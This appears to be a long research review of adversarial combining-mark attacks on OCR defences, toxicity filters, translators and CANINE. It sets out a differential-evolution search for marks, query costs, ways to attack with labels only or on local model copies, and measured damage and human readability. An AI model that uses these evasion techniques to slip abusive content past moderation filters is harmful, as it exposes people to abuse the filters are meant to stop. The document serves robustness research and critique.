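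Models resize their input, so longer lines leave fewer pixels for each character and its marks. TrOCR's 576 patches form a grid of 24 columns, each 16 pixels wide. If the image fits tightly around the text, the 24 characters of "Your house is ugly, too." get about one column each. In a line of 96 characters, four share a column and each is only about 4 pixels wide, so a dot that was clear in the short sentence may shrink to a pixel or less. Blank space also shrinks the text. If the canvas is twice as wide as the text, each character gets half as many pixels.

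A mark can even affect letters it doesn't touch. Suppose a program crops each line tightly, and an accent on a capital letter makes the image 44 pixels high instead of 40. When the model resizes the image to its usual height, every letter in the line becomes about 9% shorter than it would be without the accent.

Image resolution can completely change which text a model reads. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 300 images that each showed one text in sharp outlines and another in soft shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the models read the outlined text almost as well as people did but almost never read all of the shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, they could no longer read the outlined text but read the shaded text accurately. Accents are fine detail, like the outlines, so they are likely to be among the first things to disappear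 when an image is shrunk.

Long text has to be split across several canvases because the letters would be too small on one. Of the three ways Boucher and colleagues show to split the phrase "uncharted backwaters of the", one cuts through letters, which makes the model fail even without an attack. Another spreads "backwaters" over more canvases than necessary, so each canvas gives the model less context for recognizing an unclear letter. The edge of a canvas can also add a false space when the program rejoins the pieces.

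Most combining marks add no width, so a program that splits text by its rendered width will usually split the marked and unmarked versions at the same points. If the program counts code points instead, each mark shifts the text after it by one position, which can change where the splits fall. An attacker could use this to split an important word.

It is therefore risky to prepare marked text on one renderer and use it against another. The marks may land in slightly different places, shrink until they vanish, or turn into placeholder symbols that people notice. Boucher and colleagues report no test of marks found with one font and then used with another, so their results don't show how much of the damage would carry over. An attacker who can query the real system avoids the problem, since each output reflects that system's font, canvas and splitting. Without that access, the attacker has to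 guess the settings or look for marks that work in several fonts.

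## Black-box search with differential evolution

An attacker who can query the real system still has to choose the marks. At a thousand queries a second, trying every way of adding at most five of the 73 marks to a 20-character sentence would take about 3,500 years. Gradients are also awkward to use, even with the model's weights, because an attacker can't add a fraction of a mark and measure how the output changes.

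In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that Storn and Price published in 1997. The method maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines them into new ones, and keeps the better ones. It needs only a score for each candidate from the attacked system. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) had used it against image classifiers in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*. *Bad Characters* had used it to place invisible characters and the other older perturbations.

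### Candidates

A candidate is a list of pairs (*d*, *i*), one for each mark the budget allows. The number *d* selects a mark from the list of 73, and *i* is the number of characters before the mark in the text. Mark 0 is U+0300, mark 1 is U+0301, and so on, so the pair (35, 13) puts U+0323, a dot below, on the thirteenth character. The search does arithmetic on these numbers, so it stores them as real numbers and rounds them only when it builds the text.

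A position that rounds to −1 inserts nothing, so the budget is a maximum. The search starts close to that maximum because it draws the starting positions evenly between −1 and the length of the text, and only values below −0.5 round to −1. For a 20-character text, one starting position in 42 rounds to −1, so about 89% of the starting candidates with five pairs use all five marks.

The program inserts the marks one at a time, and each inserted mark counts as a character when the program places the next. Suppose a candidate for "It did not rain." begins with the pairs (10, 3) and (40, 6). The first pair puts a ring on the space after "It". The ring shifts the rest of the sentence by one place, so the second pair puts a hook on the i of "did". If the two pairs were in the opposite order, the hook would be on the final d.

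### What the search minimises

The objective is the number that the search is meant to minimize. Boucher and colleagues attacked five systems and chose an objective to suit each. Four read rendered text. The fifth answers questions using CANINE, a Google model that takes code points directly as input, without an image or a tokenizer.

| System | What the attacker observes | Objective |
|---|---|---|
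| TrOCR alone | The OCR text | Minus the Levenshtein distance between the OCR text and the marked input |
| TrOCR, then IBM's toxicity classifier | The score for a label | The score for the correct label |
| TrOCR, then Facebook's English-to-French translator | The French text | Similarity to a human translation (chrF) |
| A visual text model that translates German into English | The English text | Similarity to a human translation (chrF) |
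| Question answering with CANINE | The answer | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1) |

The chrF score compares short runs of characters in two translations, and a higher score means a closer match. For classifiers, the paper's "target class" is the label the attacker wants to move the system away from, not toward.

The test data came with human translations, which a real attacker rarely has but does not need. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues scored a candidate by how much the system's output differed from its output for the unaltered text, which takes only one extra query.

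The objective for TrOCR alone compares the OCR text with the marked input, so a mark that TrOCR leaves out counts as an error even if TrOCR reads every letter correctly. Almost any added mark therefore improves the score a little.

None of the objectives include readability, so the search would return five marks stacked on one letter if that gave the lowest score. Because only the budget limits how bad the text can look, Boucher and colleagues had to test separately whether people could read the results.

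A few misread characters may also do no lasting harm. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Attack*, note that attacks on programs that read text in photographs usually cause only a few wrong characters, which a dictionary or language model can easily correct. They propose a search with several populations to cause more thorough misreadings. Scoring the final translation or label avoids part of this problem, because a misreading barely changes the score if the next program recovers from it.

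### One step of the search

To improve a candidate *p*, the search picks three other candidates at random, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes a mutant:

mutant = *a* + *F*(*b* − *c*)

The differential weight, *F*, sets how far the mutant lies from *a*. Crossover then builds a trial candidate from the mutant and *p*. For each place in the list, the trial takes the mutant's pair with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps the pair from *p*. One randomly chosen place always takes the mutant's pair, so that the trial isn't a copy of *p*. In the final step, selection, the attacker gets a score for the trial from the system, and the trial replaces *p* if its score is lower than *p*'s.

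In this example, the attacker wants the toxicity filter to block a harmless sentence, "It did not rain." The objective is therefore the score for "not toxic". The budget is one mark, and *F* is 0.7. The two scores in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Pair | Mark and place | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (10, 3) | Ring above (U+030A) on the space after "It" | Not needed |
| *b* | (40, 6) | Hook below (U+0328) on the last letter of "did" | Not needed |
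| *c* | (20, 2) | Reversed comma above (U+0314) on the t of "It" | Not needed |
| Mutant | (24, 5.8) | Tack below (U+0318) on the last letter of "did" | 0.81 |
| *p* | (35, 13) | Dot below (U+0323) on the a of "rain" | 0.93 |

The mutant's mark is 10 + 0.7 × (40 − 20) = 24, and its position is 3 + 0.7 × (6 − 2) = 5.8, which rounds to 6. With only one pair there is nothing to mix, so the mutant becomes the trial. The trial scores lower than *p*, so it replaces *p*. If the trial had scored 0.95, the search would have kept *p*.

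One iteration repeats this for every candidate in the population. After the last iteration, the search returns the candidate with the lowest score. The search doesn't always succeed. In the real experiment, the filter still labelled the marked version of this sentence non-toxic.

Boucher and colleagues used a population of 32, 10 iterations and a crossover probability of 0.7. With five marks, a trial therefore takes an average of 3.8 pairs from the mutant, and any particular pair in *p* has a 24% chance of being kept in the trial. They varied *F* at random between 0.5 and 1. In the example, an *F* of 0.5 would put mark 20 on the i of "did", and an *F* of 1 would put mark 30 on the space after the word.

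The pseudo-code in *Bad Characters* and *When Vision Fails* needs correcting before use. Both papers print the difference as *b* − *b*, which is always zero. The mutant would be a copy of *a*, and the search could only reshuffle the pairs it started with. *When Vision Fails* has a second error. Its search minimises the objective but returns the candidate with the highest value, which is the worst attack in the final population. That line is correct in *Bad Characters*, where the search maximises its objective, so it may be left over from that earlier paper. These are probably misprints and not errors in the experiments.

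Differential evolution's arithmetic suits positions better than marks. Positions 5 and 6 are adjacent and often belong to the same word, so if a mark on one does damage, a mark on the other may too. Mark numbers are just places in a list, so although mark 24 comes between the ring and the hook, its shape isn't halfway between theirs. Still, Unicode groups many of the marks by where they go. U+0316 to U+0319 all sit below the letter and U+0334 to U+0338 all go through it, so a small change in the number often gives a similar mark.

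Differential evolution may therefore do little more here than try a wide range of marks and keep the ones that work. Boucher and colleagues don't compare it with random guesses using the same number of queries, so it isn't clear how much of the damage depends on the evolutionary steps.

### How many queries it takes

A 20-character text has 21 positions for a mark, including the one before the first character. One pair therefore has 73 × 21 = 1,533 possible values, and a list of five pairs has 1,533⁵, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵. Many of these lists produce the same text, so there are only about 10¹⁴ different marked texts.

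The search in the pseudo-code tries very few of them. If the program stores the scores, it makes 32 model calls to score the starting population and 32 in each of 10 iterations, for a total of 352. If it follows the pseudo-code literally, it rescores both candidates at every comparison and the whole population at the end, for a total of 672.

The experiments may have used many more calls. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, includes a version of differential evolution that multiplies the population size setting by the number of values in each candidate. Five pairs contain ten numbers, so a setting of 32 would produce a population of 320, and the search could make up to 3,520 calls.

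The paper's settings for *F* and crossover match SciPy's defaults, which suggests that Boucher and colleagues used the library. TextAttack, a toolkit for testing text models, also sets the population size to 32 in its version of the *Bad Characters* attack and passes that number directly to SciPy. Anyone repeating the combining-mark experiments would be safer following the code in Boucher's *Diacritics* (2021) than the paper.

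Under SciPy's rule, a search with a budget of one mark makes at most 704 calls, a fifth of the number for five marks. Larger budgets would then get a more thorough search as well as more marks, so some of the extra damage could come from the extra searching. SciPy's default method also replaces the random candidate *a* with the best candidate so far, so the search concentrates sooner on one promising attack.

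An attacker adding a single mark hardly needs differential evolution, since 1,533 calls cover every possibility. The attacker could also build a five-mark attack this way by fixing the best first mark, then trying every second mark, and so on. This takes roughly 8,000 calls, about twice SciPy's maximum, and could miss marks that work only in combination, but it would be a useful comparison with differential evolution.

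In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues used a population of 32 and 10 iterations because the search converged quickly. They expected larger settings to find stronger attacks, so they describe their results as a lower bound. On one graphics processor, the search took an average of 432 seconds per sentence against translation models, 51 seconds per sentence pair and 18 seconds per toxic comment. Searching against a defended system would take longer because every query also involves rendering and OCR, but attacking one comment should still take little time.

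### What the attacker has to see

For translation and OCR, the attacker needs only the system's ordinary output, because each candidate produces its own text and they can measure how bad that text is.

Classifiers give an attacker less information to guide the search. If a filter returns probabilities, the attacker can see that a mark helps when it lowers the score for "toxic" from 0.97 to 0.90, even though the label stays the same. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell that mark from a useless one. Someone posting on a forum may see only whether the comment appears.

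Hiding a model's scores doesn't stop attacks, though it is an easy precaution, as *TextDecepter* (2020) notes. *TextDecepter* attacked text classifiers using only their final decisions, and *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) did so with a search that, like differential evolution, works on a population of candidates.

In *Bad Characters*, hiding the model's probabilities from the attacker lowered the attack's success rate on sentence pairs by less than half a percentage point when up to five changes were allowed, and by somewhat more when fewer were allowed. These tests used older attacks on an undefended model, so the effect could differ for combining marks against an OCR defence.

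The search can work even when the attacker sees only labels. Until some candidate changes the label, every candidate has the same score, so selection cannot favor any of them and the search amounts to sampling. Sampling works well if successful candidates are common. If 1% of candidates change the label, 352 independent tries have a 97% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 30%. Hiding the model's scores should therefore help the defender most with texts that are already hard to attack.

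The treatment of ties also starts to matter. In the pseudo-code of *Bad Characters*, a trial replaces its parent when their scores are equal, so the population keeps changing. *When Vision Fails* requires a strictly lower score, so the same population would stay in place until a trial succeeded. SciPy's usual stopping rule ends the search when all the scores are nearly equal, which here would be after the first iteration, so an attacker with label-only access would have to change the rule.

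An attacker may not need a search to use the older tricks from *Bad Characters*. garak, a program that tests language models for weaknesses, takes what its documentation calls a "just try everything" approach to these attacks and sends many altered versions of a prompt. This is reasonable when a large share of alterations do some damage. Nobody has published that share for combining marks, so it is unclear whether an attacker using them needs differential evolution or can also just send many altered prompts.

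### Query limits

A service can slow the search by limiting queries. At 100 requests a day, 352 calls would take four days and 3,520 would take more than five weeks. The experiments don't show how well such a limit would work, because Boucher and colleagues ran all their combining-mark attacks on local copies of the models. *Bad Characters* also generally assumed unlimited queries.

The paper's tests on paid services used a smaller search, though. To save money, the researchers attacked Google's and Microsoft's translators with only 20 sentences, each under 50 characters, and limited the search to three iterations. The attacks still worked with what the pseudo-code implies were 128 calls per sentence. An attacker who only wants to change a label can save more calls by stopping at the first success, whereas the published search always runs to the end.

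The attacker can avoid the limit by searching on local copies of the models. TrOCR, Facebook's translator and IBM's toxicity classifier are all public, so an attacker who knows that a company uses them can run thousands of queries locally and send the company only the finished text. If the company uses other models, the attack works only if the marks also fool those. The older tricks did work across commercial translators, but they didn't depend on how a particular OCR program reads a particular font.

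A limit on requests might work better if the service also looked for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of requests that differ only in their combining marks. These are easy to recognise, even when they come from many accounts. But a service that can compare texts without their marks could also delete the marks before rendering.

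## Measured damage to five systems

Boucher and colleagues ran 500 texts through each of the five systems at every budget from zero to five combining marks. Each system received 500 unmarked texts for comparison and 2,500 texts produced by a search for marks that would damage its output. The search chose from the 73 combining marks that Arial Unicode MS supports.

The table gives the paper's June 2023 results for a budget of five. The researchers revised the paper in 2025 and may have changed some figures.

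| System | Texts | Score | No marks | Up to five marks | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | Short English sentences | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0 | 12 | Not applicable |
| TrOCR, then Facebook's English-to-French translator | News | chrF, 0 to 100 | 60.9 | 24.2 | 60.3% |
| TrOCR, then IBM's toxicity classifier | Wikipedia discussion comments | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% | 63.7% |
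| German-to-English visual text model | News | chrF, 0 to 100 | 57.9 | 24.5 | 57.7% |
| Question answering with CANINE | Questions about Wikipedia passages | F1, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 5.0 | 92.6% |

The last column is a poor guide to which system is weakest, because useless output scores differently on each task. Random guessing labels about half of all comments correctly, and two unrelated French sentences share enough letters to get a chrF score well above zero, but a wrong answer to a question often scores exactly zero.

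Some decline as the budget grew was also inevitable. An attacker allowed five marks can still add only four, so the best five-mark attack does at least as much damage as the best four-mark attack. The size of the decline is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurred.

### OCR and the models behind it

The experiment on TrOCR alone used sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics. Without combining marks, TrOCR's output was on average almost identical to the input, so ordinary OCR errors probably explain little of the damage in the two experiments that passed TrOCR's output to another model. Tesseract had done worse in *Bad Characters*, where it lowered the translator's score even without an attack.

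With five marks, the edit distance averaged 12, so an average of at least seven errors were something other than dropped marks. Seven errors would affect a quarter of the characters in a sentence as short as "An evil thought struck Dave."

The translation experiment tested whether such errors still do harm after another model has processed the text. Its measure, chrF, compares runs of one to six characters in the model's translation with those in a human translation. Let *P* be the share of the model's runs that also occur in the human translation, and *R* the share of the human translation's runs that also occur in the model's. With the usual settings,

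chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

The score gives *R* more weight than *P*, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something does. For example, the score is 33 if *P* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.3, but 50 if the two values are swapped.

The fall in chrF from 60.9 to 24.2 is probably too large to come from changes of wording alone. It may still exaggerate the loss of meaning somewhat, because the search selected marks that gave low chrF scores and the paper reports the same measure. Between two equally accurate translations, the search would favour the one with the less expected wording. A second measure not used in the search, or ratings by French speakers, would have shown how large this effect is.

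Five marks are also a light change to a news sentence, amounting to one mark for every 24 characters in a sentence of 120. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers fitted long sentences onto TrOCR's canvas, though it says anyone who publishes such a system should specify this.

The toxicity results are easier to interpret because each label is either right or wrong. The defended classifier labelled 438 of the 500 unmarked comments correctly, but only 159 when the attacker could add up to five marks. With 500 comments, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Two marks were enough to push accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing.

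The 31.8% accuracy reflects both abusive comments that the filter missed and harmless comments that it flagged. Boucher and colleagues don't report the two errors separately or say how many of the 500 comments were toxic. Someone posting abuse only needs the filter to miss it, so the figure doesn't measure how often that person would succeed.

Both experiments used adaptive attacks, unlike the test of the defence in *Bad Characters*, so the new results are much better evidence of how the defence performs against an attacker who knows about it.

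The paper doesn't include matching attacks on the translator and the classifier without the defence. Both models normally take encoded text, which combining marks can also disrupt. The results therefore show that re-rendering doesn't stop the attack, but not whether it makes the system more or less vulnerable.

### The visual text model

Salesky and colleagues designed the German-to-English model, which takes slices of rendered text as input. The experiment tested whether a system without a separate OCR step would avoid the problem, but the model lost nearly as large a share of its chrF score as the translator that received TrOCR's output. The two systems were tested on different languages and sentences, so the small gap between them doesn't show that either design is safer.

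The model probably translated well before the attack. Salesky and colleagues trained their larger German models on 4.9 million sentence pairs. On a 2020 set of news articles, their best visual model scored 32.9 BLEU, one point below the corresponding text model. Boucher and colleagues used German sentences from the same set, so they presumably attacked one of these larger models, but they don't identify it.

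The paper also doesn't name the font used in this experiment. Salesky and colleagues rendered their training text in Google's Noto fonts. If the attacked text was in Arial Unicode MS, the model had to handle an unfamiliar font as well as the marks. The score on unmarked text would already reflect any direct effect of the font, but unfamiliar letter shapes might also make the model easier to confuse.

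Boucher and colleagues call the German model a Vision Transformer, a name usually given to networks that divide an image into separate square patches. The German model uses overlapping slices that cover the full height of the line. The experiment tested one way of building a visual text model, and others could respond differently.

German also complicates the chrF score because adding two dots can turn one word into another. "Schon" (already) becomes "schön" (beautiful), and "Mutter" (mother) becomes "Mütter" (mothers). The attacker's search could add these dots with the combining mark U+0308. If it adds them to "schon" and the model translates the result as "beautiful", the model has read the word correctly, but its chrF score still falls. A German reader would also see the changed word.

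The paper doesn't report how many of the German attacks changed one real word into another, and its study of human readers can't show this because it used only English sentences.

### CANINE and the encoding

Boucher and colleagues included CANINE, which reads code points without rendering them, because such models are supposed to handle unfamiliar characters more flexibly than models with a fixed vocabulary.

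They also write that characters that look alike should get similar internal representations in such a model. CANINE never receives the characters' shapes, so it can learn that é and e are related only from how its training texts use them. Those texts probably contain few English words with a dot under the p.

The fall from 67.6 to 5.0 therefore shows that CANINE, like the text models in *Bad Characters*, is sensitive to unusual encodings. It isn't evidence that visual defences fail, because the paper doesn't test rendering the question and reading it back with OCR, which might have made the result better or worse.

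The score, F1, measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. It combines the share of the answer's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the answer includes. If the correct answer is "Isaac Newton" and the model gives "Newton", the two shares are 1 and 0.5, and the score is

100 × (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 67.

This way of scoring could exaggerate the damage. The questions come from SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers by copying words from a passage. If the attacker adds a mark to "Newton" in the passage, the model may still find and copy the right name, but the copy will contain an extra code point and won't match the correct answer. A single mark could therefore reduce the score for that question to zero even though the model found the right name.

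This problem can't arise if the attacker marks only the question, but the paper doesn't report where the marks went. Passages are usually much longer than questions, so five marks scattered through a passage would probably not spoil nearly every answer. Marks in the question, or on the answer itself, would explain the result more easily.

### Local copies, one OCR model and one font

The abstract of *When Vision Fails* describes attacks on production models from Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Google, and the methods section describes a planned demonstration on commercial services. But according to the paper's ethics statement, every attack ran on a local copy, not an online service.

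The five systems are also less closely connected to the four companies than the abstract suggests. Microsoft published TrOCR, IBM published the toxicity classifier, and Facebook published the French translator. Google published CANINE, but the question-answering version came from a user of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The German model came from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who had modified Facebook's software.

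An attack on a downloaded model is useful evidence because a company can deploy the same model. But a commercial service may correct spelling or remove unusual characters before the model receives the text, and the experiments don't show how much those steps would reduce the damage.

The systems date from 2019 to 2022, so their scores can't replace tests of the much larger models that companies offer in 2026.

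All the evidence on OCR comes from TrOCR. The researchers never tested combining marks against the original defence, which used Tesseract. Tesseract tends to drop accents, which might protect it from some of the marks. The results make it likely that the original defence is vulnerable, but they don't show how vulnerable.

Boucher and colleagues also didn't test whether marks that fool TrOCR work on other OCR programs or in other fonts, so their damage measurements cover only attackers who can query the target system or run a close copy of it.

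### Random marks as a comparison

The most important missing comparison is with random marks. The researchers compared marked text with unmarked text, so the damage in the table combines the effect of having any unexpected marks with the effect of the search's choice of marks and positions.

A simple control would add five marks from the same set of 73 at random positions in the same texts. If this reduced the toxicity classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 70%, random marks would account for 17.6 of the 55.8 percentage points the classifier lost in the attack, and the search would account for the other 38.2.

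Earlier work doesn't settle how the real damage would vary across the systems. Random accents badly hurt the text models that Eger and colleagues tested, but correctly placed Arabic vowel marks lowered the BLEU score of Salesky and colleagues' visual model by only about a fifth.

If random marks cause most of the damage, limiting queries offers a company little protection, because an attacker can succeed without making any. Ordinary users who decorate their messages with accents might also break the system by accident. If the search causes most of the damage, query limits and secrecy about the OCR program and font would help more.

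This control would take far less computation than the original experiments because it needs only one model run for each randomly marked text, whereas the search needs hundreds. Boucher created a public repository for the code in November 2021 and last updated it in November 2024. A 2025 listing showed one star and no forks, the copies that other users make to develop code further. People can download code without starring or forking it, but the listing suggests that little outside work had built on this code.

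Hugging Face's later *Improving TrOCR Robustness under Unicode Diacritic Obfuscation* describes a version of TrOCR that its developers retrained to recover text obscured by combining marks, so that hate-speech filters could process it. The model is meant for "Zalgo" text, in which writers pile marks onto letters until the marks spill over the lines above and below. Such text usually contains far more than five marks, so results on it wouldn't confirm or contradict the figures for the smaller attacks.

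## Whether people can still read the marked text

The attack works only if people can still read the original words, since OCR would also fail on text that nobody could read. Boucher and colleagues therefore gave marked sentences to human readers as well as to the models.

### Three standards

An altered text may look identical to the original, look odd but be just as easy to read, or take effort to read, though a patient reader can still make out every word.

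| Standard | Version of "pay" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks identical | A Cyrillic а in the middle | Show people both versions and ask whether they differ |
| Looks odd but reads the same | p̣ay | Check that accuracy and reading time match those for unmarked text |
| Reads the same only with effort | Every letter under a pile of marks | Check that accuracy stays high although reading takes longer |

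*Bad Characters* aimed for text that looks identical to the original. The later attack uses combining marks, which are usually visible, so the goal can only be text that looks odd but that people still read as the same words.

Text can look strange without being harder to read. In *The uncanniness of written text is explained by configural deviation*, Diel and Lewis found that people rated sentences with an unusual form as more uncanny than normal ones, even when both were equally readable.

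Reading past an unexpected mark seems to take little effort. Labusch, Perea and Hyönä (2025), in *The Costs of Adding versus Omitting Diacritics in Visual Word Recognition*, asked 76 native German speakers to decide as fast as they could whether a word named an animal. Some words had two dots that didn't belong, such as "Schwän" for "Schwan" (swan). The extra dots slowed people by 27 milliseconds for animal names and 39 for other words, and they gave wrong answers in only 3.5% of all trials. If each mark added 39 milliseconds, a sentence with five marks would take about a fifth of a second longer to read.

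That is probably too low for a combining-mark attack. German readers know the two dots well, and they were instructed to ignore such marks. The attack can also put a slash through an English consonant, which few readers have seen before.

### The user study

Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a US high school education through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They advertised a survey about reading short sentences and didn't mention accents. They discarded six identical low-quality responses, which left 194.

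The survey first asked people to use standard English characters to retype five marked sentences, including "The tub leaked water." and "An evil thought struck Dave." Depending on the sentence, between 93.3% and 97.9% of people retyped it correctly, if small slips in punctuation and capitals are ignored. In most errors, people replaced a marked word with a similar one, such as "tube" for "tub".

These percentages cover only three of the survey's five sentences. The paper doesn't identify the three or explain why the other two are missing. If those two were harder to read, the range makes the marked text seem more readable than it was.

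The survey then listed 12 marked sentences and asked people to tick the toxic ones. It defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make someone leave a discussion. The toxicity filter, with TrOCR in front of it, had mislabelled six of the 12.

| Sentences | Example, without its marks | Filter's label | People who judged each one correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three toxic | "Your house is ugly, too." | Not toxic (wrong) | 93.8%, 94.8%, 96.4% |
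| Three harmless | "Pic of the day Wednesday" | Toxic (wrong) | 99.0%, 99.0%, 99.0% |
| Three toxic | "this band sucks anyways" | Toxic (right) | 80.4%, 93.3%, 97.9% |
| Three harmless | "It did not rain." | Not toxic (right) | 98.5%, 99.0%, 99.5% |

The near-perfect scores on harmless sentences are weak evidence that people could read them. An unticked box counted as "not toxic", so someone who couldn't read a harmless sentence, or skipped it, still got it right. The toxic sentences, on which people averaged 92.8%, are a better test because people had to notice something rude in them. But one legible insult was enough for that, so retyping the text is a stricter test than judging whether it is toxic.

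The lowest score, 80.4%, was for "this band sucks anyways", which the filter labelled correctly. The 38 people who left it unticked may well have read it without difficulty but decided that an insult to a band wouldn't drive anyone out of a discussion.

An unmarked version of the same survey would have settled this, but the paper reports none. The retyping errors have the same problem. Boucher and colleagues count "John laid" as a mistake when the original is "John lay the ball in the box." Standard English uses "laid" there, so some people may have corrected the grammar without misreading anything. Both examples suggest that the marks did less harm than the raw scores imply.

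Other features of the survey probably made the marked text seem easier to read than it is. Unlike forum users, everyone in the survey had learned to look past the marks before judging toxicity, because the retyping instructions included a marked example with its solution.

The researchers also chose the toxicity sentences by hand, looking for short ones with fairly mild language. This makes it impossible to know how typical the sentences are, even if the researchers didn't favour readable ones. The choice also fixed the filter's score at six out of 12, so that score can't be compared with people's accuracy.

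Short sentences could bias the result in either direction. Five marks in "It did not rain." would be nearly one for every three characters, far denser than in a news article. But a short sentence is easy to reread, and nobody had to read a whole page of marked text.

With 194 people, chance shifts the result for a typical toxic sentence by only three or four percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the survey's roughly 3,300 answers all cover the same 17 sentences. That many answers could have covered all 500 comments from the toxicity attack at a budget of five, with six readers for each.

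A limit on the number of marks doesn't guarantee that text stays legible. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, collected about 30,000 judgements on English words in which lookalike characters replaced some letters. A simple model that used only the number of replaced letters and how far the replacements were from the originals agreed with the researchers' own legibility judgements just 56.7% of the time.

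Seth and colleagues also trained TrOCR to predict whether people would find an altered word legible. It reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with about 0.81 for always answering "legible". TrOCR's image features therefore seem to reflect some of what makes letters hard for people to read. A search for marks that confuse TrOCR might then tend to select marks that also confuse people, and a dozen chosen examples aren't enough to rule that out.

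Online surveys also attract careless workers. Seth and colleagues kept 150 people and excluded 686 who failed their first quality check, many of whom appeared to be submitting spam. Boucher and colleagues removed only six of 200. Marshall, Goguladinne and Maheshwari found that attention checks on Mechanical Turk had become much less effective, and blamed falling data quality mainly on workers' limited English. The high retyping scores suggest that carelessness wasn't widespread here. Any weak readers who remained would have lowered those scores, so fluent readers might do even better.

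### An earlier test with a control

Eger and colleagues included unaltered text in their 2019 test of human readers. They asked six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, to recover the original sentences from altered ones. Each condition used between 60 and 120 sentences, and no one saw more than 20 from the same condition. The researchers measured the share of characters the participants got wrong.

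Simple accents made almost no difference to how accurately people reproduced the sentences. People reproduced 72.5% of the unaltered sentences exactly, and their mistakes were often misspellings or the wrong kind of quotation mark. With accents on 40% or 80% of the characters, they reproduced 75% exactly. The share of wrong characters was slightly higher for the accented sentences, perhaps because more of them happened to contain quotation marks.

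Without the clean sentences for comparison, someone could have concluded that accents spoil a quarter of all sentences. The scoring in *When Vision Fails* was more forgiving, but ordinary copying mistakes might still explain most of its 2% to 7% error rates.

Heavier changes made the text harder to read. Eger and colleagues also tested VIPER's list based on Unicode names, and replacements chosen by image similarity. The look-alike replacements were harder to read, partly because they could turn one letter into another, such as h into b, and partly because they affected numbers. Even with 80% of characters changed, people recovered at least 93% of them in every condition. If the remaining errors fell at random, about 30% of five-letter words would contain one. Real errors probably cluster in a few difficult words, so the true share should be lower.

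This is good evidence that English readers cope with many more accents than the five in a combining-mark attack. But those accents were simple, whereas the search in *When Vision Fails* keeps whatever marks make the system fail. The earlier study had only six readers, so it also provides little evidence about people who read slowly or are still learning English.

### Marks that make a different word

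English readers can ignore most accents because few English words depend on them. In many other languages, a mark can make a different word:

| Language | Word | With one added mark | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | ano (anus) | año (year) | U+0303 |
| Vietnamese | ma (ghost) | má (mother) | U+0301 |
| Vietnamese | ma (ghost) | mạ (rice seedling) | U+0323 |
| Yoruba | ọkọ (husband) | ọkọ̀ (vehicle) | U+0300 |
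| Yoruba | ọkọ (husband) | ọkọ́ (hoe) | U+0301 |

All of these marks are among the 73 that the search could use.

The scoring problem with German "schon" and "schön" also applies here. If the search turns "ano" into "año" and the system translates it as "year", the attack appears to succeed. But "año" isn't in *R*("ano"), the set of texts that people read as "ano", so the translation is correct and a system that ignored the mark would be wrong.

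Anyone who tests the attack in Spanish, Vietnamese or Yoruba needs native readers to check that each marked sentence keeps its meaning. Labusch and colleagues avoided changes of meaning by leaving out words such as "schon", which a diaeresis turns into a different word, "schön". The high accuracy in their experiment therefore applies only to marks that produce a non-word.

Context can help people read words with the wrong marks. A Spanish reader who sees "Tengo veinte anos" will understand that the writer is 20 years old and left out the tilde. But combining-mark attacks always add marks, and added marks seem harder to discount than missing ones. Labusch and colleagues describe Spanish experiments in which one word flashed up very briefly before the word that people had to recognise. "Muneca" helped people recognise "muñeca" (doll) as much as the correct spelling did, but "moñeda" helped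 them recognise "moneda" (coin) less than the correct spelling did. In their own German experiment, an unwanted mark also slowed people more than a missing one.

Each Vietnamese syllable has one tone, so adding a second tone mark to "má" produces an invalid spelling. The reader has to guess which mark belongs there, and if both readings fit the sentence, the reader can't tell which was the original.

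Combining marks can change how people read English too. "Resume" and "résumé" are different words, although readers can usually tell from context which is meant. A mark can also make one letter look like another. In some fonts, a short stroke through the c of "pic" makes it look like an e, so a person might read "pie", as the OCR program does.

There is therefore good evidence that marks leave the meaning of short English sentences intact, apart from cases like these. In languages that use marks to tell words apart, adding marks sometimes changes the meaning.

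### Whether a moderator would notice

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) points out that visible marks matter little to someone posting abuse, but phishing emails and fake reviews have to look genuine to their readers.

Readers notice some kinds of tampering. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts in which programs had replaced words to fool a model. According to Tonni and colleagues, the participants judged 60% of these texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that smaller studies had been too optimistic about such attacks. Boucher and colleagues didn't ask whether their marked sentences looked suspicious. Readers might mistake a hyphen-like mark on a space for a typing error, but they probably wouldn't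 mistake a hook under an English t for one.

A human moderator who could read the marked text may never see it. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes how large platforms usually screen posts with software and send only the uncertain cases to people. If the software confidently labels an abusive comment harmless, the comment reaches its target without human review.

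In the user study, the filter wrongly flagged three harmless sentences and missed three insults. A moderator who reviewed only flagged comments would see the harmless sentences and could easily clear them, since 99% of people recognised each one as harmless. The moderator would not see the insults, which would already be online. This kind of review would therefore correct many of the false alarms that the attack causes but few of the misses.

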